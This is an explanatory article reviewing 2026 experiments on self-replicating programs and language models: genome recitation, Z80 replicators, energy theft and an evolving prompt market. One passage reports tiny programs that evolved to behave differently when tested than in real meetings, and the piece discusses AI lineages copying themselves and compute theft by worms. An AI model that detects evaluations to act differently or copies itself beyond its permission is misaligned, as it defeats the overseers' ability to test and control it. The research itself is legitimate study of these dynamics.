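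The child learned its genome much sooner than it acquired its parent's knowledge. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it emitted worked. If selection rewarded only working copies, a lineage could save most of its compute by stopping the teaching there, but each generation would have less knowledge than the last. It is uncertain how much knowledge more teaching would preserve. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the parent's lead on the benchmarks, but a straight line fits about as well.

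Qwen3-0.6B also could not have written the genome, so Hintze trained it to recite one. Of the other models asked to write one, five leading models and two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters succeeded. The smallest of these has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, which already took a lot of compute to train.

### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started without any replicators. They filled 32 grids with a total of 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. Each grid had its own formula for the programs to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n.

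The system itself never copies a program. It joins two programs end to end, runs the combined code and cuts the result in half, so a program spreads only if the code overwrites its partner with a copy. Before each meeting, the system tests one of the two programs on its formula. A program that fails gets to interact 30% of the time. For one that passes, the probability is

p = 1 − 0.3 × k/512

where k is the average number of steps it used, up to a maximum of 512. A correct answer in 50 steps gives a probability of 97%, a little over three times that of a program that fails. Avida's reward for its hardest function was ten times as large.

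The first successful replicators used a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, they overwrote programs that calculated well but could not copy themselves, so the number of formulas the population could calculate fell. Programs built around a single block-copy instruction then replaced these replicators. The new programs needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for arithmetic, and the number of formulas the population could calculate rose again.

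Compact copying routines would have taken over even without the tests, because mutations are less likely to hit a short routine. But across 100 runs of each kind, they took over faster when calculation improved a program's chances. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the block-copy instruction and two related instructions, a more complicated copying loop evolved, but it reliably took over only in the runs with tests. Efficient copying and skill reinforced each other here, because a program could use every byte it saved on copying for calculating.

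Programs that copied themselves still had to use some of their 32 bytes for copying. In a control experiment, the system copied the programs, so they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. These programs solved quadratic formulas in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50 to 60% for programs that had to copy themselves. They solved cubic formulas in 21 to 31% of runs, compared with 4 to 7% for the self-copying programs. Commercial AI models resemble the control programs because companies copy them, so the models can specialize in what customers want.

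As in Avida, hard tasks depended on easier ones. Grids that exchanged no programs solved only linear formulas. When programs had a 5% chance of meeting one from anywhere in the population, solutions to simple formulas could develop into solutions to harder ones.

Some programs also evolved to behave differently when tested. During tests, the system put the input number in a part of the processor that held zero during real meetings. In a minority of runs, programs used this difference to stop early during tests, which reduced the penalty for steps, while still copying themselves in real meetings. A small penalty for running during tests was enough to select for programs that could distinguish tests from real meetings, even though programs of 32 bytes are too small to contain a plan to deceive.

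### Stealing from a shared supply

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) added energy to a similar world of 16,384 programs. Each program receives 24 units per round and uses one for every instruction it executes. When two programs meet, the one with more energy runs more often. A good replicator needs about 11 instructions, which leaves about 13 units to save. A program can also use a STEAL instruction to take energy from its partner, but it gains only 80% of what the partner loses, and the rest disappears.

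If programs steal 16 units at a time, the payoff formula that Jha and colleagues give produces these changes in a program's energy.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

The programs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains more by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two that steal end up with less than two that don't. In standard models, stealing takes over when strangers meet at random and remember nothing, but it stayed uncommon in the main experiments.

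One explanation is that programs that steal too much run out of energy before they finish copying themselves. Two programs without savings have 48 units of energy between them. A program that steals δ units with each of its 11 copying steps uses up 11 × (1 + 0.2δ) units, which is more than 48 if δ is greater than about 17. In a test without mutation, programs that stole were indeed much less successful when δ was 32 than when it was 16.

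Further experiments showed that starvation can't be the whole explanation. Jha and colleagues varied the efficiency of stealing from 25% to 95%, and δ from 4 to 64. By the same formula, programs that steal should starve at almost every tested value of δ when efficiency is 25%, and at none when it is 95%. Yet these programs made up about 21% of the population at 25% efficiency and 20% at 95%.

Timing also seems to matter. In a simplified model, stealing took over when copying depended on the programs' energy after an encounter, and died out when it depended on their energy before the encounter. In the full system, a program with large energy reserves can overwrite its partner while the partner is still stealing. But in another version, where the program with more energy always ran first and programs with large reserves received no free energy, stealing 16 units at a time spread through a large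 part of the population.

Stealing is therefore self-defeating only under some conditions, and compute theft may not meet them. A worm can start copying itself from a hijacked machine immediately, which is closer to the version of the simplified model in which stealing won.

The last experiment in the series tests scarcity more directly. Programs received free energy only when their reserves fell below a threshold, and they could earn more by adding two numbers. The less free energy was available, the more often they solved these problems. This supports the claim that scarce compute favors useful work when that work is rewarded. The reward was large, since a correct sum could earn 120 units of energy, five times the free allowance.

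### Fines for errors and charges for tokens

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment on a capable language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty agents solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

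One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged 1 unit for each token they produced.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 383 |

The figures are averages of ten runs. Some of the improvement under fines may have come from the way the model rewrites prompts, because accuracy also tended to rise when prompts were copied at random. Accuracy fell under token charges despite that tendency, so selection clearly caused the fall. Prompts in that market came to include phrases such as "Silence is mandatory", which stopped the model from working through the problem. The agents never learned how they were paid, so they could not have planned these changes.

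Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market with both fines and a charge per token, but their averages suggest how agents might fare in one. If a token costs c units, an accurate agent gains 70 − 443c per round after fines and a terse agent gains −350 − 160c, so the accurate agent does better as long as a token costs less than about 1.5 units. At 1 unit, both lose money, but the accurate agent loses it more slowly. *Lark* (2025), a method for evolving plans written by language models, does penalize both poor quality and excess tokens, but it is an optimization tool whose software does all the copying.

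### Did cheap copying ever compete directly with paid skill?

Competition for compute favored capable programs to some extent in the experiments by Cicala and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. Programs that only copied themselves shared a population with programs that also gained an advantage by calculating, and calculation spread where it was rewarded. But every program was 32 bytes long, so skill did not make a program larger to copy, and the calculations took few instructions. Avida's adjustment for length had removed a similar disadvantage for longer programs. Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for running but not for being copied, and Hintze selected for skill and for copying that used little compute in separate runs.

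Hintze's figures show how much the result of a direct contest would depend on the allocation rule. Suppose one lineage needs 0.0026 TFLOP per copy, the block catcher needs 23.1, and both copy equally accurately. Under the budget rule, the first lineage leaves 39 offspring and the block catcher 16. They would tie if the block catcher's skill earned it a budget of about 62 TFLOP instead of 40. If each parent instead had to supply all the compute used to train each copy, and was charged for nothing else, the block catcher would need almost 9,000 times as much compute per copy as its rival. AI systems that rent their hardware are closer to the second case.
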